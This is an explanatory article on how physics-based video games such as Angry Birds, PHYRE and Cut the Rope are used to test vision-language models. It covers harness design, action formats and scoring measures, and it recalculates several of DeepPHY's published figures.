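# Physics-based video games as tests of vision-language models: what they measure about planning and physical reasoning

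## What a physics-based game test is

A physics-based game test evaluates a vision-language model (VLM) by having it play a video game in which objects fall, swing and collide. A VLM takes images and text as input and writes text, which can include commands to a game. Researchers have built such tests from Angry Birds, Atari titles, The Incredible Machine, Minecraft and several research simulators. The score is usually the share of levels solved, but people interpret it in quite different ways.

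In Angry Birds, for example, the player uses a slingshot and a limited supply of birds to destroy all the green pigs in and around structures of wood, ice and stone. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025), a suite of six physics games and simulators for testing VLMs, includes 34 levels of the game. At each turn, the model gets a screenshot, the rules, a list of the level's birds (two blue, three yellow and one black in one level) and a record of its earlier shots. It answers with a line of code such as `shoot(angle=45, power=0.8)`, where the angle runs from 0 to 90 degrees and the power from 0 to 1. The game computes the bird's flight and any collapse, and the next screenshot shows the result. The model shoots again if both pigs and birds remain.

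The observation is what the model receives at one step, here a screenshot and its accompanying text. The action is the launch command. A model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop of observing, acting and receiving the result. The game's physics engine computes how objects move, collide and fall. Another piece of software, the harness, connects the model to the game. It supplies the images, keeps a record of past shots and turns the model's answer into a move.

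The harness varies a good deal between tests. For Cut the Rope, a puzzle game about swinging candy, Xu and colleagues pause the game after every action, take a screenshot and resume only when the model has issued a new command, so a slow model is not at a disadvantage. *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability* (Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein, 2026) describes a harness for The Incredible Machine 2, a 1990s game about assembling chain-reaction contraptions. This harness shows the model its five latest actions with the matching screenshots and accepts five commands: click, hover, drag, wait and finished.

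### What the screenshot leaves out

A physics engine uses numbers that don't appear on the screen. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) lists location, size, mass, friction and density among the properties of objects in Angry Birds, and a player can see only the first two. It adds that nobody knows the exact result of a shot until it has been made.

The technical term for this situation is partial observability. Xu and colleagues model each attempt at a level as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism with six parts (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). S is the set of true physical states, including hidden quantities, and A is the set of actions. T, here the physics engine, determines the next state from the current state and action. R is the reward, which in DeepPHY comes only when the agent completes the task. Ω is the set of possible observations,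 and O is the rule that links states to observations. The difficulty lies in O, because two scenes that differ only in the weight of a block can produce the same screenshot but require different shots.

*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) sorts physical properties by what a viewer needs to see to identify them. Size and position are visible in a single frame, velocity takes several frames, and mass and electric charge show only when objects interact. Angry Birds is fairly easy by this standard, because a block's appearance shows its material. The survey's entry for Phy-Q, a set of Angry Birds levels, accordingly lists no property that only an interaction would reveal. Velocity also matters less in Angry Birds, since the structures normally stand still while the player takes aim. It matters a great deal in an Atari game, where one frame of a ball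 in mid-air does not show whether the ball is rising or falling.

A model can also use a missed shot as a measurement. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) tests that skill outside games. The model sees a picture of one experiment, showing, for example, how far a block coasted. It must then either answer a question about a new trial or ask for a further measurement of mass, friction, bounce or spring stiffness. The best of six open models made both decisions correctly for only 5.9% of image pairs. Some models also misread the measurements, miscalculated or broke the required answer format, so poor judgement about when to measure cannot be the only cause of the low score.

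### Four abilities in one shot

Suppose a pig stands on a wooden shelf behind a stone wall. The model has to find the pig, the shelf, the wall and the slingshot in the image. It has to predict the bird's arc and what will happen to the shelf when something hits it. Then it has to choose a plan, perhaps to lob a bird over the wall now and save the black bird, which explodes, for the stone. Finally, it has to turn that plan into an exact launch angle and power.

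An error in any of these four steps leaves the pig standing, and the score doesn't show which step failed. Suppose a model got each step right 70% of the time, with independent errors. It would succeed with about 24% of its shots (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A model that saw, predicted and planned perfectly but wrote the right numbers only 24% of the time would get the same score, though it would need different fixes.

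Test designers have found ways to test these abilities separately. Triebel and colleagues test them in stages: locating objects, knowing their properties, predicting outcomes, manipulating parts with the mouse, and finally solving whole puzzles. In May 2026 they reported results for five models, most of them small or a generation old: UI-TARS 1.5 7B, Qwen2.5 VL 7B, Qwen3 VL 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. None solved a full puzzle, but the earlier stages showed clear differences between the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini were the best at naming objects but drew boxes that overlapped them poorly, while the two Qwen models showed roughly the reverse pattern.

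Another method is to replace one ability with a perfect substitute. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) has a model write a program that plays a game. It then scores the program's strategy using perfect information about the scene instead of the model's own perception code, so any remaining failures cannot come from perception errors.

Reading individual failures also helps, though it doesn't always show their cause. In *VideoGameBench* (2025), which gives models only the raw frames of commercial games, every model identified that the door out of the first room in a Zelda game was at the bottom of the screen. The models then pressed "down" repeatedly, wherever the character was. The paper describes this as a gap between knowing and doing, but a model that had misjudged the character's position would also press "down".

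### How a game differs from an exam or a video question

In most tests of physics knowledge, nothing moves in response to the answer. A written problem states the relevant quantities, or enough to derive them, and asks for a formula or a number. Models have become very good at such problems. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) describes a simple agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview that earned full marks on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad in all five runs. As Huang points out, the model was released after the competition, so its training data may have included the problems.

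Huang extracted the text by hand, cropped the figures to remove empty background and split double figures in two, so that the agent would not misread the layout. Two of the three problems still required measurements from figures, and for those the agent had a component that could run code on the image. An exam can therefore depend on vision too, but careful preparation can reduce that dependence. An exam answer also doesn't change the problems that follow, whereas a bad first shot in Angry Birds changes the structure that the second bird has to hit.

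Questions about videos come closer to a game, because the model has to extract the scene from images. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, give the example of a cone rolling towards a wall. The model has to predict whether the cone will pass through a hole in the wall and reach its goal, or stop because the wall is solid. They criticize such tests for combining perception and physics in one accuracy figure, and they added separate perception questions about the objects and motion in each clip. In the version where the clip stops before the outcome, GPT-4o was right on 56.0% of the videos for which it had passed all the perception questions and on 54.4% of the others. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts. That is plausible, but with accuracy so close to chance, many correct answers must be lucky guesses,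 which would not depend on perception.

Melnik and colleagues call a benchmark interactive if an agent can act in it and passive if it can't. Only 5 of the 16 benchmarks in their survey are interactive. In a game, the model has to come up with its own shot instead of choosing between given outcomes, and the physics engine determines whether the shot works. The model can also fail because its commands are imprecise or because of a problem in the harness, which a multiple-choice test largely avoids. A model can therefore score very well on passive tests and poorly in a game, and the poor game score does not by itself show that the passive scores were misleading.

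### Planning ahead or step by step

Games also differ in when the agent must commit to its actions. In PHYRE, a two-dimensional simulator, the agent places one ball in the scene and can then only watch. In I-PHYRE, a related simulator, the agent submits a complete list of blocks to remove, each with a time in seconds. Xu and colleagues call this in-advance planning. If the plan fails, the agent gets feedback and must write a whole new one, with up to ten tries. In Kinetix, the agent switches motors and thrusters on and off. It sees a new image after every command and can correct itself, which Xu and colleagues call on-the-fly planning.

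Success is stronger evidence of foresight when the agent must plan all its actions in advance, because a full plan works only if the agent foresaw the whole chain of events or got lucky. An agent that decides step by step can succeed with much weaker foresight if it sees well and reacts sensibly.

Xu and colleagues classify Angry Birds as step-by-step because the agent looks again between birds. Each shot still has to be planned in advance, though, because the model cannot steer the bird after launch. The Incredible Machine combines step-by-step play and advance planning differently. The player can take time moving parts around and checking each placement on the screen, then starts the machine to find out whether the design works.

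### How much physics the games demand

Physics puzzles require the most physical reasoning. Angry Birds, Cut the Rope, PHYRE, billiards and The Incredible Machine all depend on how objects will move, but the physics involved differs. Billiards involves spin and friction, Cut the Rope involves tension and swinging, and Angry Birds is largely about collisions and the stability of structures. Designers can also reduce the physical reasoning required by leaving out some puzzles. Triebel and colleagues excluded those that would need repeated trial and error, such as aiming a cannon so that its ball drops straight into a pipe.

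Fast arcade games test a narrower skill, which is keeping track of where everything is and predicting where it will be a moment later. The Atari 2600 had 128 bytes of working memory, and its cartridges typically held two to four kilobytes of code (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, *The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). That left little room for an elaborate physics engine, so objects mostly follow short, fixed rules. *AtariBench* (2026) attributes 66 of the 100 failures it analyzes to wrong estimates of the moving scene and 15 to bad planning from a substantially correct estimate.

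Block worlds such as Minecraft require little physical reasoning. Gravity acts on the player and on a few materials, but a block of stone stays in mid-air when someone digs away the ground beneath it. A player mostly needs knowledge of recipes, tools and creatures, and the patience to carry out many steps in order. Xu and colleagues go further and say that game environments in general, including Atari and Minecraft, tend to have simplified physics that lets an agent bypass physical reasoning. That seems fair for Minecraft but a little harsh for Atari, where intercepting a moving ball requires a simple prediction of motion.

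The best-known of these testbeds existed before VLMs could play games. The Angry Birds competition began in 2012, and its organisers offered entrants a vision program that converted screenshots into lists of objects. The Arcade Learning Environment, published in a journal in 2013, was used with programs that learn from reward or search through possible futures. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added thousands of Minecraft tasks stated in plain English, along with a large collection of videos, wiki pages and forum posts for agents to learn from.

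### Four readings of a score

Xu and colleagues take the scores to measure physical reasoning, and they labelled the objects in several of their games so that the scores would depend less on visual perception. Low scores may still reflect poor perception. In *Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs*, Gemini 3 Pro solved 23 of 28 levels from a text description of the scene, while the best model without one solved 9. Low scores may also reflect the software around the model. Triebel and colleagues attribute near-zero results on VideoGameBench to the benchmark not giving models the information human players would find in the manual. Or the scores may measure planning and knowledge of the particular game, since a model could do well because it knows the rules and tricks of Minecraft or Angry Birds rather than because it can work out what a falling object will do.

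## How scenes, controls and time are specified

The designer of a game-based test decides what image the VLM receives, what responses it can give, and whether the game pauses while it answers. These choices determine how much of the work the harness does and how much is left to the model, so two tests built on the same game can require quite different abilities.

### What the model sees

In Angry Birds, Xu and colleagues give the model raw screenshots with no labels on the structures and pigs, so it has to find each object, recognise its material and judge distances without a scale. Image size also matters, because small objects blur when the picture shrinks. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* uses 640 × 480 pixels for Space Invaders and 480 × 720 for a tile-matching puzzle.

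Xu and colleagues describe the labels in Angry Birds somewhat inconsistently. When they discuss the results, they write that clear labels mark every interactive element, including slingshots, and infer that the models struggled with reasoning rather than perception. But the only annotation they describe for this game is the list of birds, so a model could still have lost levels by misjudging the picture.

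A grid overlay lets the model read a position as a number instead of estimating coordinates. For PHYRE, the model gets the scene twice, once plain and once under a grid of 25 cells. It still has to identify which cell lies above the target object.

When objects are numbered, the model can name its target without giving a location. In I-PHYRE each removable block has a number, and in Kinetix the motors and thrusters have tags such as M0 and T0. Xu and colleagues also redrew the Kinetix scenes because the original colours made motors and thrusters hard to tell apart. These labels remove much of the need for grounding, the step from an intention ("the left motor") to the right object on the screen.

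In Cut the Rope, the harness numbers the air cushions, the bubbles (which a program tracks live) and the pins that hold the ropes. The model must still see where each rope leads, so it can name a pin correctly and still cut the wrong rope. To justify the labels, Xu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 a level with four ropes, two of them crossing, and asked how many there were and what each one connected. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted three and corrected itself only after a hint. o3 counted four but misidentified what they connected, and the hint did not help. The labelling also affected which levels Xu and colleagues used. They kept 88 of 125 and dropped those where the view scrolls or the harness could not locate the objects in real time.

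The billiards game uses a simulator called Pooltool but replaces its three-dimensional view with a flat view from above, so the model doesn't have to correct for perspective when estimating the distances between balls.

A symbolic state removes vision altogether. In the number matrix for I-PHYRE, each object is a row of nine numbers. The first four give the coordinates of its two ends, and the fifth gives its radius (for a block, half its thickness). The last four are yes-or-no flags for whether the player can remove the object, whether it can move, and whether it hangs on a stick or a spring. One scene includes these two rows:

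```
[200, 280, 400, 280, 10, 0, 1, 0, 0]   a plank that can move
[260, 250, 260, 250, 20, 0, 1, 0, 0]   a ball
```

Vertical coordinates increase downwards. The ball's centre is at 250 and its radius is 20, so its lowest point is at 270. The plank's centre line is at 280 and its half-thickness is 10, so its upper surface is also at 270. A model can therefore work out by addition and subtraction that the ball is resting on the plank. Other rows list removable blocks under both ends of the plank and a gap in the floor just beyond its right-hand end. The obvious first idea is to remove the right-hand support so that the balls roll into the gap.

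The model has to identify the contact, the supports and the gap from the labelled image of the same scene. When an object hangs on a spring, the image has the advantage of showing what is at the other end, while the matrix only flags that the object is on a spring.

Xu and colleagues note that GPT-4 originally played I-PHYRE from the matrix alone. For DeepPHY they switched to numbered images, and their summary of the conversion lists only the image. But in the prompt they still ask for each block's position in the "configuration array", so the models may have received the matrix too. If they did, the I-PHYRE scores are very weak evidence of how well the models perceive images.

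### What the model may write

People play these games with a mouse or a finger, so the most faithful control is a point on the screen. Triebel and colleagues keep the mouse for The Incredible Machine 2, where a model that knows exactly where a ramp belongs still fails if it drags the ramp slightly to one side. Some developers build vision-language-action models with a dedicated output for movements. Triebel and colleagues cite earlier research in which a standard VLM did surprisingly well by writing its actions as text. They infer that a standard VLM can reason well enough to act in complex environments, provided that text can express the actions.

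Xu and colleagues consider exact coordinates, forces and angles in free text unreliable, so they replaced most of them with menus or short commands. The table lists these conversions, with counts calculated from the ranges in their prompts.

| Environment | What the model writes | Possible choices | What the model no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | A cell and a size | 125 | Place the ball exactly |
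| I-PHYRE | A list of blocks with removal times | About 530 million for four blocks, in steps of 0.1 seconds | Click on blocks at the right moment |
| Kinetix | One integer for each motor and thruster | Up to 324 per command | Set intermediate forces |
| Pooltool | A speed and a point on the cue ball | 27 | Aim |
| Angry Birds | An angle and a power | 91 whole-degree angles, any power from 0 to 1 | Trigger the birds' special abilities |
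| Cut the Rope | A named command with an object's number or a waiting time | Depends on the level | Find and swipe the rope |

The billiards conversion is the most drastic. The harness always aims the cue at the lowest-numbered ball on the table, so the model doesn't need to judge angles. The model picks one of three speeds (2, 5 or 8 metres per second) and one of nine points to strike on the cue ball, which determines the spin.

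In Kinetix, a motor can run forward, run in reverse or stay off, although the simulator accepts any value from −1 to 1. Each command lasts for 16 steps of the physics engine, so an attempt of 256 steps contains 16 decisions. These limits make the task manageable for a slow model, but they may make a level harder if it needs a gentle or very short push.

A small command language such as `shoot(angle, power)` keeps more of the player's original choice. In Angry Birds, it still omits the tap during flight that makes the yellow bird speed up and the blue bird split into three. Xu and colleagues tell the model to assume that the tap will come at the best moment, so the test doesn't measure how well the model times it. In Cut the Rope, the commands include `cut_pin(id)`, `pop_bubble(id)` and `sleep(seconds)`, along with two for declaring the attempt a success or a failure.

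In most of their prompts, Xu and colleagues also forbid any text besides the command. This affects GPT-4o more than o3, because o3 can reason before it answers, while GPT-4o has no separate reasoning phase and so cannot write out a calculation before giving an angle.

For I-PHYRE, the model might write the timed list `[{"time": 0.5, "index": 2}, {"time": 2.1, "index": 0}]`, which removes block 2 at 0.5 seconds and block 0 at 2.1 seconds. The original *I-PHYRE* (2023) shows that changing the order or timing of removals can produce entirely different events. It also includes a combined strategy, where the agent plans every removal in advance but recalculates its timing after the first one. DeepPHY leaves this strategy out, so a model that gets the first removal slightly wrong cannot adjust the second.

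### From continuous placement to 125 actions in PHYRE

PHYRE shows how much adapting a test for vision-language models can change it. Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) designed the puzzles in *PHYRE* for programs that train on a simulator. The puzzles take place in a two-dimensional world with gravity, a little friction and a few kinds of object, such as balls, bars and jars. In the version that DeepPHY adapts, the player adds one red ball and wins if the green object touches a blue or purple target for at least three seconds. The DeepPHY prompt includes the contact requirement but omits the three seconds. If the original rule still applies, a model can follow the prompt and still lose because the contact was too brief.

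Bakhtin and colleagues withhold exact positions, masses and velocities from their agents, arguing that people can't perceive these directly either. The agents get an image of 256 × 256 cells, each with one of seven values such as "dynamic goal object" or "background". These values specify each cell's role, so a program can read it without having to recognise anything. A VLM instead gets an ordinary coloured picture and a legend in the prompt.

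The original action consists of three continuous values (x, y, r), where x and y give the ball's position and r its radius. The ball may not overlap another object or extend outside the scene. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (2020) explains that the radius also determines the ball's mass, so a larger ball hits harder as well as taking up more room. The same paper includes a puzzle in which a small change to the ball turns a failure into a solution.

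Xu and colleagues divide the scene into 5 × 5 cells, put the ball at the centre of the chosen cell and offer five ball sizes. This gives 125 possible actions, such as `Cell: 17, Radius: 3`. Bakhtin and colleagues estimate that a reasonable division of the continuous action space has about a million actions, and their trained agents ranked 10,000 candidate actions.

On a scene 256 pixels wide, each cell is 51.2 pixels wide, so the position a player wants can be up to 25.6 pixels from the nearest cell centre along each axis. According to the prompt, the ball's radius ranges from about 1/128 to about 1/8 of the image width, or from 2 to 32 pixels. The largest ball therefore doesn't fit in any of the 16 border cells, whose centres are only 25.6 pixels from the edge, so at most 109 of the 125 actions can be legal in any level.

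The grid removes the need for precise positioning, but it can also rule out the solution. For example, if the solution is to drop a ball on the left end of a seesaw and no cell centre lies above that end, the model cannot carry it out even if it has the right idea.

Bakhtin and colleagues checked that the original levels had stable solutions, meaning ones that still work when the ball moves by half a pixel in any of eight directions. They accepted a level if a statistical test on random placements indicated that at least about one legal placement in 100,000 was a stable solution. This check does not ensure that a level is solvable on a grid that can move the ball by 25 pixels, and a coarse grid is likely to miss a rare solution. If one placement in 1,000 solves a level, and grid points are no better than random ones, the probability that all 125 actions miss is 0.999¹²⁵, or about 88%. If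 one placement in 100 works, the probability is about 28%.

Neither the first version of DeepPHY nor the one Xu and colleagues published in 2026 reports how many of the 1,000 test levels have a solution on the grid. Trying every action on every level would take only 125,000 simulations, or 125 per level, whereas Bakhtin and colleagues simulated 100,000 actions per level.

The results of DeepPHY's random player are indirect evidence that some levels have no solution among the 125 actions on the grid. The player solved 22.7% of the levels at least once, in what appear to be five runs of ten tries per level. If every level had at least one solution and the player picked each action with equal probability, its chance of solving any given level in 50 tries would be at least 1 − (124/125)⁵⁰, or about 33%. Dividing 22.7 by 33.1 suggests that at most about 69% of the levels have a solution on the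 grid, so roughly three in ten may be impossible. This estimate assumes that the player picked actions with equal probability, but Xu and colleagues do not describe its method in detail. If the assumption is right, the best PHYRE result in DeepPHY, o3's 23.1% in 2025, should be compared with a maximum of about 69%, not 100%.

*ICPRL* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a later work by an overlapping team, uses a finer grid of 8 × 8 cells and offers eight sizes, which makes 512 actions. To collect training examples, the team searches each level for every successful action and skips levels that have none. PHYRE scores from the two works are not directly comparable because their grids and test levels differ.

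DeepPHY also treats illegal placements differently from the original. Bakhtin and colleagues reject them without counting them as attempts. DeepPHY's prompt lists them among the failed attempts, so a model that misjudges whether a ball fits seems to lose one of its ten tries.

### How exact a slingshot shot must be

Angry Birds has no such grid, so the model has to supply precise numbers itself. A simple calculation shows how precise. Suppose a bird leaves the slingshot at speed v and angle θ, lands at the height it started from and meets no air resistance. After t seconds it has travelled a horizontal distance of v cos(θ) t, and its height is v sin(θ) t − ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The height returns to zero at t = 2v sin(θ)/g. The range R is the horizontal distance at that moment:

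R = v cos(θ) × 2v sin(θ)/g = v² sin(2θ)/g

If a slingshot has v²/g = 10 metres, a bird launched at 30 degrees lands 8.66 metres away, and one launched at 32 degrees lands 8.99 metres away, about 0.33 metres farther. The same two-degree change has a larger effect on a flat shot (about 0.65 metres between 10 and 12 degrees) and almost none near 45 degrees, where the range is greatest (about 2 centimetres between 45 and 47).

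Small errors in power matter more. If speed is proportional to power, the range grows with the square of the power. Raising the power from 0.80 to 0.85 therefore multiplies the range by (0.85/0.80)², an increase of about 13%, or 1.1 metres for the shot at 30 degrees.

To hit a pig half a metre wide at the 8.66-metre mark, the model has to get the angle right to within about 1.4 degrees if the power is fixed at 0.80, or the power right to within about 0.012 if the angle is fixed. Whole degrees are therefore precise enough, but steps of 0.1 in power are much too coarse, since going from 0.8 to 0.9 lengthens the shot by 27%. A model that gives power to only one decimal place can still hit the pig by adjusting the angle.

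The model starts without the value of v²/g or the number of pixels in a metre. A model that can do the arithmetic needs only one test shot, as long as the harness shows it where the bird landed. If a bird launched at 45 degrees lands 500 pixels away, then v²/g is 500 pixels at that power, and the formula gives the range for every other angle and power.

The formula also gives two angles for the same landing point, because sin(2θ) has the same value for θ and 90° − θ. Shots at 30 and 60 degrees both land 8.66 metres away, at the same speed. The low shot peaks at 1.25 metres and arrives with about 1.7 times as much horizontal speed, which is useful for pushing over a tower. The high shot peaks at 3.75 metres and comes down steeply. If a stone wall 1.5 metres high stands at the 7-metre mark, the low shot hits it at a height of about 0.8 metres, while the high shot clears it at about 2.3 metres.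 Choosing between the two requires a judgement about the structure, which isn't part of the range formula.

In actual levels, pigs sit above or below the slingshot, and the yellow bird accelerates in flight. One way to handle this uncertainty is to prefer shots that leave room for error. *ICPRL*, by Xu and colleagues, uses a second model to predict whether a proposed shot will succeed, then repeats the prediction for shots that differ by 5 degrees or by 0.1 in power. A shot scores higher if these nearby shots are also predicted to succeed. On the 8.66-metre shot, changing the power by 0.1 moves the landing point by at least 2 metres, so this method favours big targets over narrow ones.

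### Whether the game waits

In DeepPHY's version of Cut the Rope, game time passes only while an action runs. With a running clock, the game continues while the model works on its answer, as it does for a human player. At 30 frames per second, the game advances 150 frames if the model takes five seconds to answer. A test with a running clock therefore also measures speed, so the result can depend on the server as well as the model.

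A test harness can pause a browser game that has no suitable pause function by controlling the game's clock. Browser games get the current time and the signal to draw the next frame from the browser. The harness in *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* replaces the browser functions that provide these with its own, so no time passes in the game while the model generates its response. After each action, the harness runs the game for a fixed number of milliseconds, which differs from game to game.

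Pausing the clock makes almost no difference in Angry Birds but a large one in Cut the Rope. Candy on a one-metre rope takes about a second to swing from one side to the other, and a human player watches it and cuts at the right moment. A VLM with a paused clock sees a still image and has to decide how long to wait before cutting, for example with `sleep(seconds=0.5)`. It doesn't need to react quickly, but it still has to predict the swing, unless it requests many very short waits and checks the candy after each one.

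*AtariBench* repeats each chosen action for three frames, which allows ten decisions per second of play. Longer actions save time and money, but the model has to predict further ahead before it can correct a mistake.

### What the model remembers

When velocity matters, the harness has to supply earlier frames as well as the current one. In Kinetix, Xu and colleagues give the model the five previous scenes and the commands that followed them. They also list the resulting distances between objects as numbers. A model that interprets images poorly can use these numbers to check whether its last command moved the green shape closer to the blue one, so Kinetix isn't a purely visual test.

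In PHYRE, the model receives the cells and sizes it has already tried, whether each try failed or was illegal, and one key frame from each attempt. Bakhtin and colleagues gave their agents access to images from the whole simulation. A single frame may show that the green ball missed its target without showing which collision sent it the wrong way. The prompt also includes an instruction not to repeat a failed combination.

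Feedback in words can help much more than that, depending on who writes it. The "Failure Diagnosis" section of the I-PHYRE prompt includes entries such as "Early removals causing [specific effects]". The model gets only a generic checklist if the brackets are left unfilled, but if someone fills them in, it gets an explanation of its mistake, and working that out is a large part of the physical reasoning. Xu and colleagues don't make clear which version the model received.

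The billiards prompt contains only the current table and no record of earlier shots, although Xu and colleagues write that models generally act on their past interactions. GPT-4o-mini played the same shot every time, at medium speed and with top spin. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that it lacks genuine physical reasoning, but they also mention that a low randomness setting made its output deterministic. The missing record may also have contributed, since nothing in the prompt showed that the last shot had failed and that a different one might be better.

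## How play is scored and what chance achieves

GPT-4o-mini's repeated billiards shot gave it a success rate of 100%, the highest in DeepPHY's version of the game. The success rate is the share of levels that a player solves:

success rate = levels solved / levels attempted

A win rate is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the player won. Xu and colleagues (2025) report that the same shot happened to pot the 9-ball on the eighth try in each of 100 games. Neither the shot nor the game varied, so the later games added almost no information. A player that picked its shots at random won 48% of its games.

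A success rate also depends on how many attempts the player gets. Success within K attempts, or s_K, is the share of levels solved on or before attempt K. The random billiards player solves 2.33% of levels on the first attempt, 18.33% within six and 48% within fifteen, although its play never improves. Success rates are therefore comparable only for the same K, and a success rate that rises with K is not in itself a sign of learning.

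### Measures that leave out failures

Average attempts is the mean number of tries a player needed on the levels it solved. If it solved level i on attempt a_i, then

average attempts = (sum of a_i over solved levels) / (number of solved levels)

The average number of tries leaves out unsolved levels, so a player that solves only the easiest ones can seem to need few tries. In billiards, the human players won every game and needed 12.34 tries on average, against 7.88 for the random player. In PHYRE, Claude 4.0 Sonnet averaged 3.25 tries but solved only 2.45% of the levels, while o3 averaged 4.58 tries and solved 23.06%.

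The PHYRE averages of four to five tries, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that models learn little from failed attempts, are close to what guessing produces. A player with a constant 1% chance of winning on each try would spread its few wins almost evenly over the ten tries and average about 5.4, and the random player averaged 5.00.

The paper bases the opposite conclusion about I-PHYRE on o3's average of 2.84 tries, but that figure doesn't match its own attempt-by-attempt results. Those results imply that o3 succeeded in 98 of 120 plays (40 levels, three runs each), at an average of 2.4 tries. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which solved 17.5% of the levels, the published average is 1.48 tries, but the attempt-by-attempt results imply 4.1. The recalculated averages show o3 needing fewer tries than Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which reverses the published order.

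Star counts have the same weakness. Angry Birds awards one to three stars for a completed level, with more for using fewer birds and destroying more of the building. The random player averaged 2.33 stars on the levels it completed, more than the human players (2.00) or any model. It completed only 6 of the 34 levels, presumably easy ones where one lucky shot is enough. Xu and colleagues cite similar averages for Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2.30) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.22) as a sign that the models can produce precise shots, but these averages are poor evidence of precision because random shots scored higher. If failed levels count as zero stars, the random player averages 0.41, the best model 0.79 and the human players 1.29.

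The original *I-PHYRE* avoids this problem by scoring every game. Success earns 1,000 points, and the player loses 10 points for each block removed and 1 for each second. A player who succeeds in five seconds by removing three blocks scores 965. The success bonus is so large that the average score mostly reflects the success rate rather than efficiency.

### AUCCESS and pass@K

PHYRE has its own measure, AUCCESS, which combines the success rates for 1 to 100 attempts into one weighted average. Bakhtin and colleagues give the success rate at attempt k the weight w_k = ln(k + 1) − ln(k), so that early successes count most:

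AUCCESS = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k, for k = 1 to 100

The weights add up to ln(101). The first attempt carries 15% of the total and the first ten carry 52%. A player that solves every level on its second attempt scores 85%. A player scores 50% if it solves every level on its tenth attempt, or if it solves half the levels on its first attempt and never solves the others. DeepPHY stops after ten attempts, so its results can't be converted into AUCCESS.

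Pass@K is common in tests of models that write code, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of K independent answers is correct. If p_i is the chance of solving level i on a single try, then

pass@K = average over all levels of [1 − (1 − p_i)^K]

The tester has to estimate p_i. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends running each problem n times, counting the c successes and estimating pass@K as 1 − C(n − c, K)/C(n, K), where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K runs out of n. With one success in ten runs, pass@5 is 50%. Putting the measured rate of 10% into the first formula gives 41%, and the paper shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@K.

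Pass@K rewards variety and hides unreliability, because one success in K runs counts as much as K successes.

### What ten guesses achieve in PHYRE

DeepPHY's random player solves 1.12% of the PHYRE levels on its first attempt and 7.64% within ten. If it had the same 1.12% chance of solving every level on every attempt, it would solve 10.7% within ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9888¹⁰).

The actual figure is lower because levels differ in difficulty. If one level has a 20% chance of success per try and another has none, the average chance is 10%. Ten tries at a uniform 10% would succeed 65% of the time. But the first level would be solved within ten tries 89% of the time and the second never, so the average is 45%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) accounts for this variation by giving each problem its own success probability, p_i, in its definition of pass@K. *How Do Large Language Monkeys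 Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds the same effect in language models solving mathematics problems. The failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with more tries, but the average failure rate falls much more slowly because some problems have a tiny chance of success.

Levels with no solution on DeepPHY's grid would lower the maximum possible score, but they can't explain the whole shortfall. If 69% of the levels were solvable, as estimated earlier, and all of those were equally hard, the random player would still reach 10.4%. The solvable levels must therefore vary a lot in difficulty. Bakhtin and colleagues saw this in the original game, where random play solved some levels within a few attempts and needed thousands for others.

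The table shows the same calculation for four models. The last column gives the share of levels solved at least once in what appear to be five runs.

| Player | First attempt | Within ten attempts | Ten independent tries at the first-attempt rate | At least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 1.12% | 7.64% | 10.7% | 22.7% |
| o3 | 2.87% | 23.06% | 25.3% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50% | 16.37% | 14.0% | 27.0% |
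| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.40% | 8.97% | 3.9% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.90% | 8.20% | 17.5% | 8.2% |

After each failure, o3 is shown a key frame of what went wrong. If it used that information well, its later attempts should be much better than its first, and its total should be far above 25.3%. Its total was slightly below that, which suggests it learned little.

The comparison does not rule out learning, because differences between levels lower the share that independent tries would solve. Suppose o3 could solve only 30% of the levels, with the same chance on each. Its first-attempt rate on those levels would be 9.6%, and ten independent tries would solve 19.0% of all levels. A result of 23.06% would then suggest improvement.

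o3 may have improved between its first and second tries. It solved 2.87% of the levels on the first and 4.1% of the remaining levels on the second. If each level had a fixed chance of being solved and the tries were independent, this share could only fall, apart from random variation, because the easier levels go first. After the second try the share did fall, to 1.9% on the tenth.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above the uniform-rate figure, so their later guesses were better than their first ones. They may have learned from the key frames. But Claude's first guesses did worse than random ones, and the prompt forbids repeating a failed action, so just having to try something else could have helped. Running the same models without the key frames would help separate the two explanations.

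### Why random play overtakes most models

Within one run of ten attempts, 13 of the 16 models solve more PHYRE levels than the random player. In DeepPHY's pass@5 results, only o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet do.

Xu and colleagues define pass@K as the share of levels solved within K attempts, but their numbers don't fit that definition. The random player's pass@1 is 7.8%, which is close to its success rate within ten attempts and far above its first-attempt rate of 1.12%, so each "attempt" in pass@K seems to be a full run of ten tries. The random player's success rates are also all multiples of 0.02%, as they would be for five runs of 1,000 levels each.

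The models also play at a temperature of 0.1 here, the same low randomness setting that led GPT-4o-mini to repeat its billiards shot, so a model's new run often repeats its old one. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, scores 8.2% after both one run and five. If the random player picks each action with equal probability, it tries about 41 different actions per level in 50 tries. Its advantage in pass@5 comes from exploring more of the grid, and a higher temperature might narrow the gap without improving a model's understanding of physics.

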